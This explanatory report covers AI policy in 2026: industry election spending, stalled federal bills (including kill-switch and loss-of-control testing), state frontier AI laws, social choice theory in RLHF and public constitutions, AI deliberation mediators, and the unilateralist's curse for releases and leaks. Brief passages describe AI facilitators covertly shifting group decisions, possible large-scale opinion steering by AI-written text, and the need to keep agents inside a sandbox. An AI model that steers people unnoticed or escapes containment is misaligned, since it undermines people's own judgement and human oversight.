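AI companies and their investors paid for much of the election fight over AI. They spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor.

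Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three pro-Bores groups spent nearly $19 million in total. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the issue. Legislators elsewhere might still conclude that sponsoring such a law attracts well-funded opposition.

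After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, Sledge found, and Leading the Future was mostly supporting candidates in safe seats. Its allies spent heavily in one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, as Stan notes, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the party's poor results overall.

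Olson's argument fits only part of this. A few donors with a great deal at stake did organise first, and Leading the Future had about $100 million when it launched in August 2025. But they won few victories, and in the most expensive race the side that wanted more regulation spent more. Much of that side's money came from a single company, Anthropic, and its staff. Part of the industry had changed sides, as DuPont did in 1986, while the public still had difficulty organising. It is uncertain how long Anthropic and its staff would keep paying if the rules began to cost them more than their rivals.

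### Why Congress had not acted

Congress had no shortage of proposals. In September 2026 it had several with support from both parties, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes:

- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill would make large developers publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years.
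- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working with Ted Cruz on a fourth bill, which they had not yet released.

None of the proposals had enough support to pass. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the plan to override state laws because they feared losing strong state rules in exchange for a weak national one. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee responsible, opposed overriding the states for that reason. Republicans wanted the industry to lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could slow themselves down if they wished, and that the country would lose its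 edge over China under a moratorium.

Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the pre-election break until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Neither effort had led to a law by early December. Concern about AI had spread to Congress, but members could not agree on which bill to support, and the leaders who set its schedule were in no hurry.

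Trump's opposition gave Republicans another reason to wait. On 14 September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. This is partly true, since it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June. After the White House accord with the companies, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

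Over two months, Trump went from denying the danger to saying that someone should manage it, while still opposing strict laws. His position will matter even after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, because overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### What the states did

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements.

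| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

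All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, so fewer opponents could block a bill there than in Washington. The laws also had support within the industry, since Amodei writes that Anthropic backed all of them. The laws' requirements are fairly light. Companies must describe their precautions and disclose serious failures, but they can develop AI at any speed.

Amodei defends starting with disclosure as the right approach for its time. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so strict rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws later. Amodei now thinks it is time for those laws, and wants binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Waiting can help lawmakers target the right risks, but it also means they face an industry with far more money to fight regulation.

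Enforcement is still mostly untested. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but its law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, and a company in a close race might willingly pay that for a few weeks' lead. A lawsuit could cost more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate and the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, companies may have to take precautions that no legislature has specified.

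### How far law has followed opinion

By December 2026, American law had moved only a short way in the direction most people wanted. About two-thirds of adults thought AI was developing too fast, but no law limited how fast it could be developed. Public opinion had stopped only local data centres, which voters could decide on directly, and a developer stopped in one place can often build in another.

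Less than five months had passed since the attack, which is quick compared with responses to earlier technologies. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists found the ozone hole and thirteen years after the first warning. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick way to do it. This record would be hopeful if AI were developing slowly, but Amodei thinks AI could go from a curiosity to matching a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act.

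Polls can be a poor guide to policy on a technical subject, so some people would be relieved that law has not followed opinion more closely. The answers depend heavily on the question. In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50.

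The public may also push hardest on the wrong problem. In the same poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, and 21% named job losses. A law that made AI companies pay for their own power would satisfy many of these voters but do nothing to keep agents inside a sandbox. Amodei thinks the hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. That would explain why it is so intense and why meeting the specific complaints may not end it.

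Pollsters who ask whether AI is moving too fast usually don't mention the drawbacks of slowing down. Fox News did in December 2025, when it asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 still chose careful development. Voters disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28% naming the industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

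So the polls are better evidence about how much risk people will accept than about which rules would reduce it. The public has a strong claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since it would bear the consequences, and on this point it agrees with many of the people who build AI. Choosing the rules takes more knowledge than a poll respondent can be expected to have, but it doesn't necessarily take a scientist. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the kind of DNA experiments discussed at Asilomar, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the work and appointed a board of residents, most of whom were not scientists. The board spent months questioning experts on both sides, then recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

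## How many people's views are combined into one decision

The residents' board in Cambridge was small enough for its members to talk until they agreed on a recommendation. A country has to turn millions of conflicting opinions about AI into one policy, and the result can depend on the method it uses. Social choice theorists have known since the 18th century that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every voter is sensible and means well.

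### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose a country can let AI companies race, make them pace, or stop frontier development altogether. Its voters fall into three equal groups.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Race | Pace | Stop |
| Group 2 | Pace | Stop | Race |
| Group 3 | Stop | Race | Pace |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer racing to pacing, so racing beats pacing by two to one. Pacing beats stopping by the same margin, with the support of groups 1 and 2, and stopping beats racing with the support of groups 2 and 3. Whichever policy the country adopts, two-thirds of its voters would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in 1785.

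A voter could have a coherent reason to put the middle course last, as Group 3 does. This voter might believe that only a complete stop would remove the danger, and that pacing would delay new medicines and help China catch up while leaving the danger almost as large. If stopping is impossible, this voter would rather have the benefits of AI early. All three groups may want AI to go well for everyone.

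In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the country first votes between racing and pacing, racing wins and then loses to stopping. If it first votes between pacing and stopping, pacing wins and then loses to racing. If it first votes between stopping and racing, stopping wins and then loses to pacing.

The cycle disappears if everyone judges the policies on a single scale. In order of speed, the policies are stop, pace and race. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Groups 1 and 2 already have such preferences. If group 3 ranked pacing second, pacing would beat each of the other policies by two to one. Pacing would still beat both if only slightly more than half of group 3 ranked it second. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences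 are single-peaked, the favourite of the middle voter on the scale can't lose to any other option.

Polls on whether AI is moving too fast or too slowly put every respondent on a single scale, so they can't show how many people think like group 3.

### One set of ballots, three winners

Even without a chairperson who controls the order of votes, someone has to choose a voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. This section uses the three AI policies as the options.

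| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Race | Pace | Stop |
| 4 | Race | Stop | Pace |
| 9 | Pace | Stop | Race |
| 4 | Stop | Race | Pace |
| 2 | Stop | Pace | Race |

- **Borda count** gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. Stopping wins with 25 points, ahead of pacing with 24 and racing with 20.
- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is stopping, and passes its six votes to those voters' second choices. Racing then beats pacing by 12 to 11.
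- **Ranked pairs** compares the options two at a time and, if there is a cycle, ignores the narrowest victory. Here that is racing's 12–11 win over pacing. Pacing beats stopping by 13 to 10 and stopping beats racing by 15 to 8, so pacing comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for society, and asked for five things:

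- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Society's ranking is complete and consistent, so if society prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does society.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting between pairs fails the consistency condition, as the cycle shows. Borda count fails the fourth condition. If all 23 voters ranked racing last but kept their order for the other two policies, pacing would overtake stopping by 36 points to 33.

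Democratic choice can still work despite the theorem. Single-peaked preferences avoid the problem by ruling out some combinations of rankings, and Conitzer and colleagues note that most practical rules violate the fourth condition. Another option is to ask people how strongly they feel, but that gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two people rate a proposal 6 out of 10 and a third honestly rates it 3. The average is 5. If the third person claims to rate it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what they want. Taking the middle rating instead gives 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by exaggerating. No such fix works in general, because under every reasonable voting rule people can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

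Some proposals for AI leave this choice of rule open. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want the most powerful AI systems to follow "the will of humanity". They would record it in a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future. They acknowledge that reaching a decision requires a rule for combining the rows, but they take no firm position on which rule is right. The choice of rule can change the decision, as the 23 ballots show.

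### Wishes and judgements

People who disagree about AI may want different things, or they may want the same thing and disagree about the facts. How much risk to accept for earlier cures depends on what people want, so the best a group can do is decide by a fair rule. Whether a 60-day wait would prevent accidents is a factual question, which a group can get wrong.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the conditions under which a majority is likely to be right about a fact. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. But adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

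Independence is the assumption that fails most easily. Suppose every voter relies on the same safety tests, which point the right way three times out of four. Each voter has a 70% chance of being right when the tests point the right way and a 30% chance when they mislead, so each is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Chance that the majority is right | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
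| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |
| Same tests, each right 60% of the time | 71% | 75% |

If voters all rely on the same evidence, and that evidence points to the right answer 75% of the time, even a million voters could not do better than 75%, because they would all be misled together. Something similar could happen if most people got their information about AI from a few companies or asked the same chatbot.

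A group can also reach judgements that contradict each other. Suppose three regulators agree that a company should delay a model only if the model is dangerous and waiting would reduce the danger.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Would waiting help? | Should the company wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

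Each regulator is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a delay, and a majority also rejects the delay. The company therefore has to wait if the regulators vote on the reasons, but can go ahead if they vote on the conclusion.

### Whose preferences a model learns

AI companies already combine people's views when they train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the AI to produce answers that score well. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which people to ask, what they should look for and how to combine their choices. Developers have often recruited these people through online job platforms. A more democratic company could ask a representative sample of the people its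 AI affects, or let them elect representatives.

The usual way of building a reward model treats disagreement as noise around a single shared view. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, it ranks the answers as a Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate, which may make a chatbot bland.

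Adding a near-copy of an existing answer can also change the winner under Borda count. This weakness matters more for chatbots than for elections, because a language model can easily write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins by 60 points to 40. Then someone adds a near-copy of B that everyone likes a little less than B. A now gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

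A reward model has to judge answers that nobody has compared, so it learns which features people like instead of scoring each answer separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make it score one answer above another even when everyone ranked the second higher. The proof covers a simplified kind of reward model, and people rarely agree so completely, but any ordinary voting rule would follow a unanimous preference.

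Simple comparisons also don't show how much people care. If people split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two camps with strong opposing views. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two per person can under certain assumptions.

When preferences form a cycle, a chatbot can give different answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mix would be more popular on average. In the three-group example, it would give each policy a probability of one-third. This could be a fair way to answer a controversial question, but a government doesn't have this option, because a country can't race, pace and stop at once.

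Any rule for combining people's views can only use the views of those who were asked. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback narrows the opinions a model expresses towards those of specific groups.

### A constitution written by the public

Some developers also train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers according to a list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic wrote the original list. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to see what would happen if members of the public wrote one.

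Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275.

Software sorted the participants into two groups of people with similar opinions, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose the larger group contains two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of it supports a statement that only 40% of the smaller group supports. About 77% of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.38, well below the cutoff of roughly 0.72 for keeping a statement. This scoring gave each group considerable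 power to block what the other wanted, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also more often described what an AI should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what to avoid.

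The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a standard test of social bias, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who tried them found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model was more likely to decline to give a political opinion.

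The public's principles changed the model without making it noticeably less capable. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed them, and they left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Most people can agree that an AI should be both honest and kind, so the hardest choices arise when such principles conflict.

### An AI mediator

Voting takes people's opinions as they are, but people may change their minds when they hear from others. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to have mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion at once. A referendum includes everyone but involves little discussion, while a citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public can discuss an issue carefully for days or weeks, includes very few people.

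Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could ease this conflict. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, with a rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system writes new versions.

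The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing popular statements. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, where members only read and rated one another's opinions, the level of agreement didn't change.

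The machine's statements also gave weight to minority views. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the human mediators were not professionals. Groups also seemed to converge when the human wrote the better statement, so the benefit may come partly from having a mediator at all.

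The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so it can help a misinformed group agree on something false. It is therefore better suited to combining people's wishes than their judgements. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* adds that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic discussion depends. Members of the Habermas Machine groups never spoke to each other directly, so they had little chance to build trust.

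In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest including more people by dividing, for example, 1,000 residents among 100 tables of ten. An AI mediator would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statements at every level. If each stage followed its majority, a view held by only 216 of the 1,000 residents could win, with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters. To prevent this, the mediator would have to carry minority views up to the next stage.

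Ordinary language models may not reliably represent everyone's views when they summarize large discussions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which draws on contributions from 7,500 Americans, found that the models' summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. People's time is also limited, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator does not reduce the reading and writing that participants have to do. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but the result would then depend on how well each AI understood the person it represented.

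### Helping groups to think

Three experiments published in 2026 tested AI in live discussions among groups of three. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups to choose the best of three job candidates, a question with a correct answer. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate. Members could find the best one only by sharing what they knew.

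A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33%) were correct. With an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and challenged early agreement, 26 of 46 (57%) were correct. The AI did not know which candidate was best. The success rate was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to agree.

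In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI before the discussion began. They assigned each of 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning, answer similar questions alone in writing, or watch an unrelated video. The participants then discussed a disputed policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

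Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, and about 62% of them scored above the typical group that had watched the video. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members initially disagreed. The total change in people's opinions was about the same in all three conditions, so there was no sign that the chatbot was pushing them in a particular direction. However, the same model coached the participants and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured its own style of reasoning. Human checks of 108 messages reduce this concern but don't rule it out.

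In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities after a series of five-minute discussions. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was just as unequal as before.

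Córdova's groups had a correct answer to find, while the charity groups had to resolve a disagreement about values. AI may therefore help most when people need to pool what they know. But all these discussions were short, and the charity experiment used small models from 2025. More capable models might be better facilitators, but they might also influence people's decisions more.

### Who asks the question

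Whoever runs a public process can shape the result before anyone votes. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, decided which proposals were relevant and set the cutoff for inclusion. They were open about this and tried to stay neutral. The larger choice was to ask participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one, or how quickly.

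In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the programme and found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely discussed. It recommends other kinds of participation, perhaps organised from outside the technology industry. An outside organiser would still have to choose a question and a voting rule, but would have less reason to avoid questions that could cost the company money.

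Persuasion by the AI is harder to notice than a biased question. Participants in the charity experiment reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced their decisions, so their satisfaction would not have revealed the problem. A 5.5-point shift would be enough to reverse a 52–48 referendum. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) warns that small biases in AI-written text could gradually shift public opinion if they spread across large platforms, though it relies partly on a simplified mathematical model. Such biases would also be the kind of shared error that weakens Condorcet's theorem, since millions of people might use the same model.

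AI assistance doesn't always change people's views. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people in divisive online conversations an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. The assisted people's partners rated the conversations more highly, and neither side's policy positions changed. For less neutral systems, *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing how people's views change after talking to a chatbot with how they change in deliberative polls, where a sample of the public discusses an issue using balanced information. Organisers could also run the same process with several models and check whether the results agree.

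80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* argues that AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation could help people avoid disastrous mistakes, and that the world needs them before the most dangerous AI systems arrive. It also warns that powerful groups will probably get the best tools first and could use them to gain an advantage over everyone else.

### Who has to obey the answer

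Even a fair process with a clear result may change nothing, because a company can ignore it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* acknowledges that only a few companies, investors and policymakers have power over AI's direction. The Project's approach was to bring the public's views directly to them, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives well-meaning leaders better information about what people want, but doesn't require them to act on it. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the public's constitution to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it was free to leave out the rest.

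The residents' board in Cambridge could also only give advice, but it reported to a city council that had already halted the research and could have kept it halted. A public process on AI would have similar force only if it reported to a government that could stop a training run or a release, or if the company bound itself in advance to accept the result. A company would risk much more by promising to obey the public on whether to slow down than by consulting people on a chatbot's manners, especially if its rivals made no such promise.

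## How a well-meaning actor who acts alone can do harm

A group that decides by majority can overrule a member who has misjudged the facts, but not when any member can act without the others' consent. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from Europe, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

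*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. A harmful act tends to happen when any one of several well-meaning actors can do it, because only one of them has to misjudge it. Austin wanted to hunt, but the curse doesn't require selfishness. Every actor in the paper's model wants what is best for everyone, and they disagree only about whether the act would help.

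### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of n actors has a chance p of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently, each holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor independently has a 10% chance of taking the harmful action, the chance that at least one of five will take it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten actors the chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. The risk grows because the most optimistic actor decides the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic, even though its members are no more careless.

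The chance of a mistake also depends on how harmful the act is. In the model, each actor's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. With five actors, this gives:

| True value of the act | One actor misjudges it | At least one of five goes ahead | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
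| −0.1 | 46% | 95% | 0.10 |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 0.22 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.02 |

Terrible acts rarely happen this way, because almost everyone can see that they are terrible. The expected harm is greatest for acts that do real damage but are not obviously bad. Poor evidence makes the problem worse. If people's errors in judging the act's value were twice as large, the chance that someone would do the act with a value of −2 would rise from 11% to 58%. Experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI, so their errors may well be large.

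*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on how people behave in such situations, including imagined dilemmas for elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and lawyers, and economic games for members of the public. Participants often went ahead when the act looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Some held back because they didn't want sole responsibility for a bad outcome, but this usually wasn't enough to cancel the curse. The curse was weaker when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, which is roughly the position of those who run frontier companies.

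### What the remedies demand

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a post about groups that campaign for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, gives an example with invented numbers. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful act, there is only a 35% chance that all of them avoid it. If checking their own reasoning and having others check it cut each group's error rate to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%. But the actors need to know who the others are and have time to consult them. Consultation can also be dangerous, because asking others whether to publish a dangerous method may mean revealing it. The actors may also still disagree after a full discussion.

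An actor who can't consult the others can still correct for the fact that the most optimistic one decides. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so careful bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a well-meaning actor can consider that its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise the act happens anyway. Their holding back suggests that they think the act is harmful. Suppose the act is as likely to be good as harmful, and five actors independently judge it, each with a 90% chance of being right. If one thinks the act is good and the other four think it is harmful, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful.

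But if all five reasoned this way, nobody would act, even when they all thought the act was good. Each should instead require stronger evidence before acting. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, estimates of the benefit are typically off by about 1 unit. An actor should then go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 units when one other actor could also act, and more than 1 unit when three others could. To apply this correction, an actor needs to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable they are, and be confident that they are making the same correction.

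The actors can also defer to the group while keeping their own opinions. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it would not protect the group from that person's mistakes. Deference requires people to hold back even when they are convinced they are right, and to trust others to do the same.

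The following table compares some of these rules for five independent actors who each judge correctly 90% of the time.

| Rule | A harmful act happens | A good act fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 41% | 0.001% |
| Anyone in favour tosses a coin and acts only on heads | 23% | 5% |
| One member, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
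| Any one member can block the act | 0.001% | 41% |

Voting works best here, but someone has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have gained that ability but thought the act was a bad idea. A vote among frontier companies, for example, would exclude everyone who decided not to start one because it seemed too dangerous. It would also exclude the billions of people affected by the result.

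### When one actor can block a good act

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. If an act needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides, and a group of well-meaning actors will block too many good acts. For instance, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect an honest misjudgement of what would be best for the world.

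An agreement to slow down AI could fail in the same way. If six companies all had to consent to a good agreement, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one would block it 47% of the time. A law that binds every company avoids this problem because it doesn't need all of them to agree.

A good act is very likely to happen when any single actor can do it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that if one state found ways to align AI and shared them, other states would probably adopt them. Letting every actor publish therefore helps when the information is mainly useful for safety, but it is dangerous when the information is mainly useful for attacks.

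### Publishing, releasing and leaking

A company that publishes a dangerous method or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't take them back once other people have copied them. As more companies become able to build a dangerous model, the chance grows that one of them will wrongly release one.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. People who want companies to release model weights similarly worry about a few companies controlling AI.

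OpenAI's founders planned for this danger inside their own organisation. In November 2015, Sam Altman proposed that any technology that might endanger humanity should need the board's consent before release, according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). In an early mission statement, OpenAI promised formal processes, in the long term, for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Such rules can stop one employee from releasing a model, but if five companies each have a careful board, any one of those boards can still approve a harmful release by mistake.

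Leaks involve many more potential actors. If 1,000 employees could each leak a dangerous method, and each had only a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance of a leak would be 63%. Companies therefore have a good reason to limit access to such information, although the same limits can hide misconduct.

### Founding a company because others would do it worse

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion. He first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb and shared the idea with colleagues in Britain. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

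The founders of OpenAI reasoned similarly about Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In their public announcement that December (copied on the Future of Life Institute's website), the founders wrote that the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests.

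Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later told Fortune (2023) that the group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values. In 2023 Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started another rival, xAI. Hagy (2023) reported that Musk and Altman both thought AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would serve human interests.

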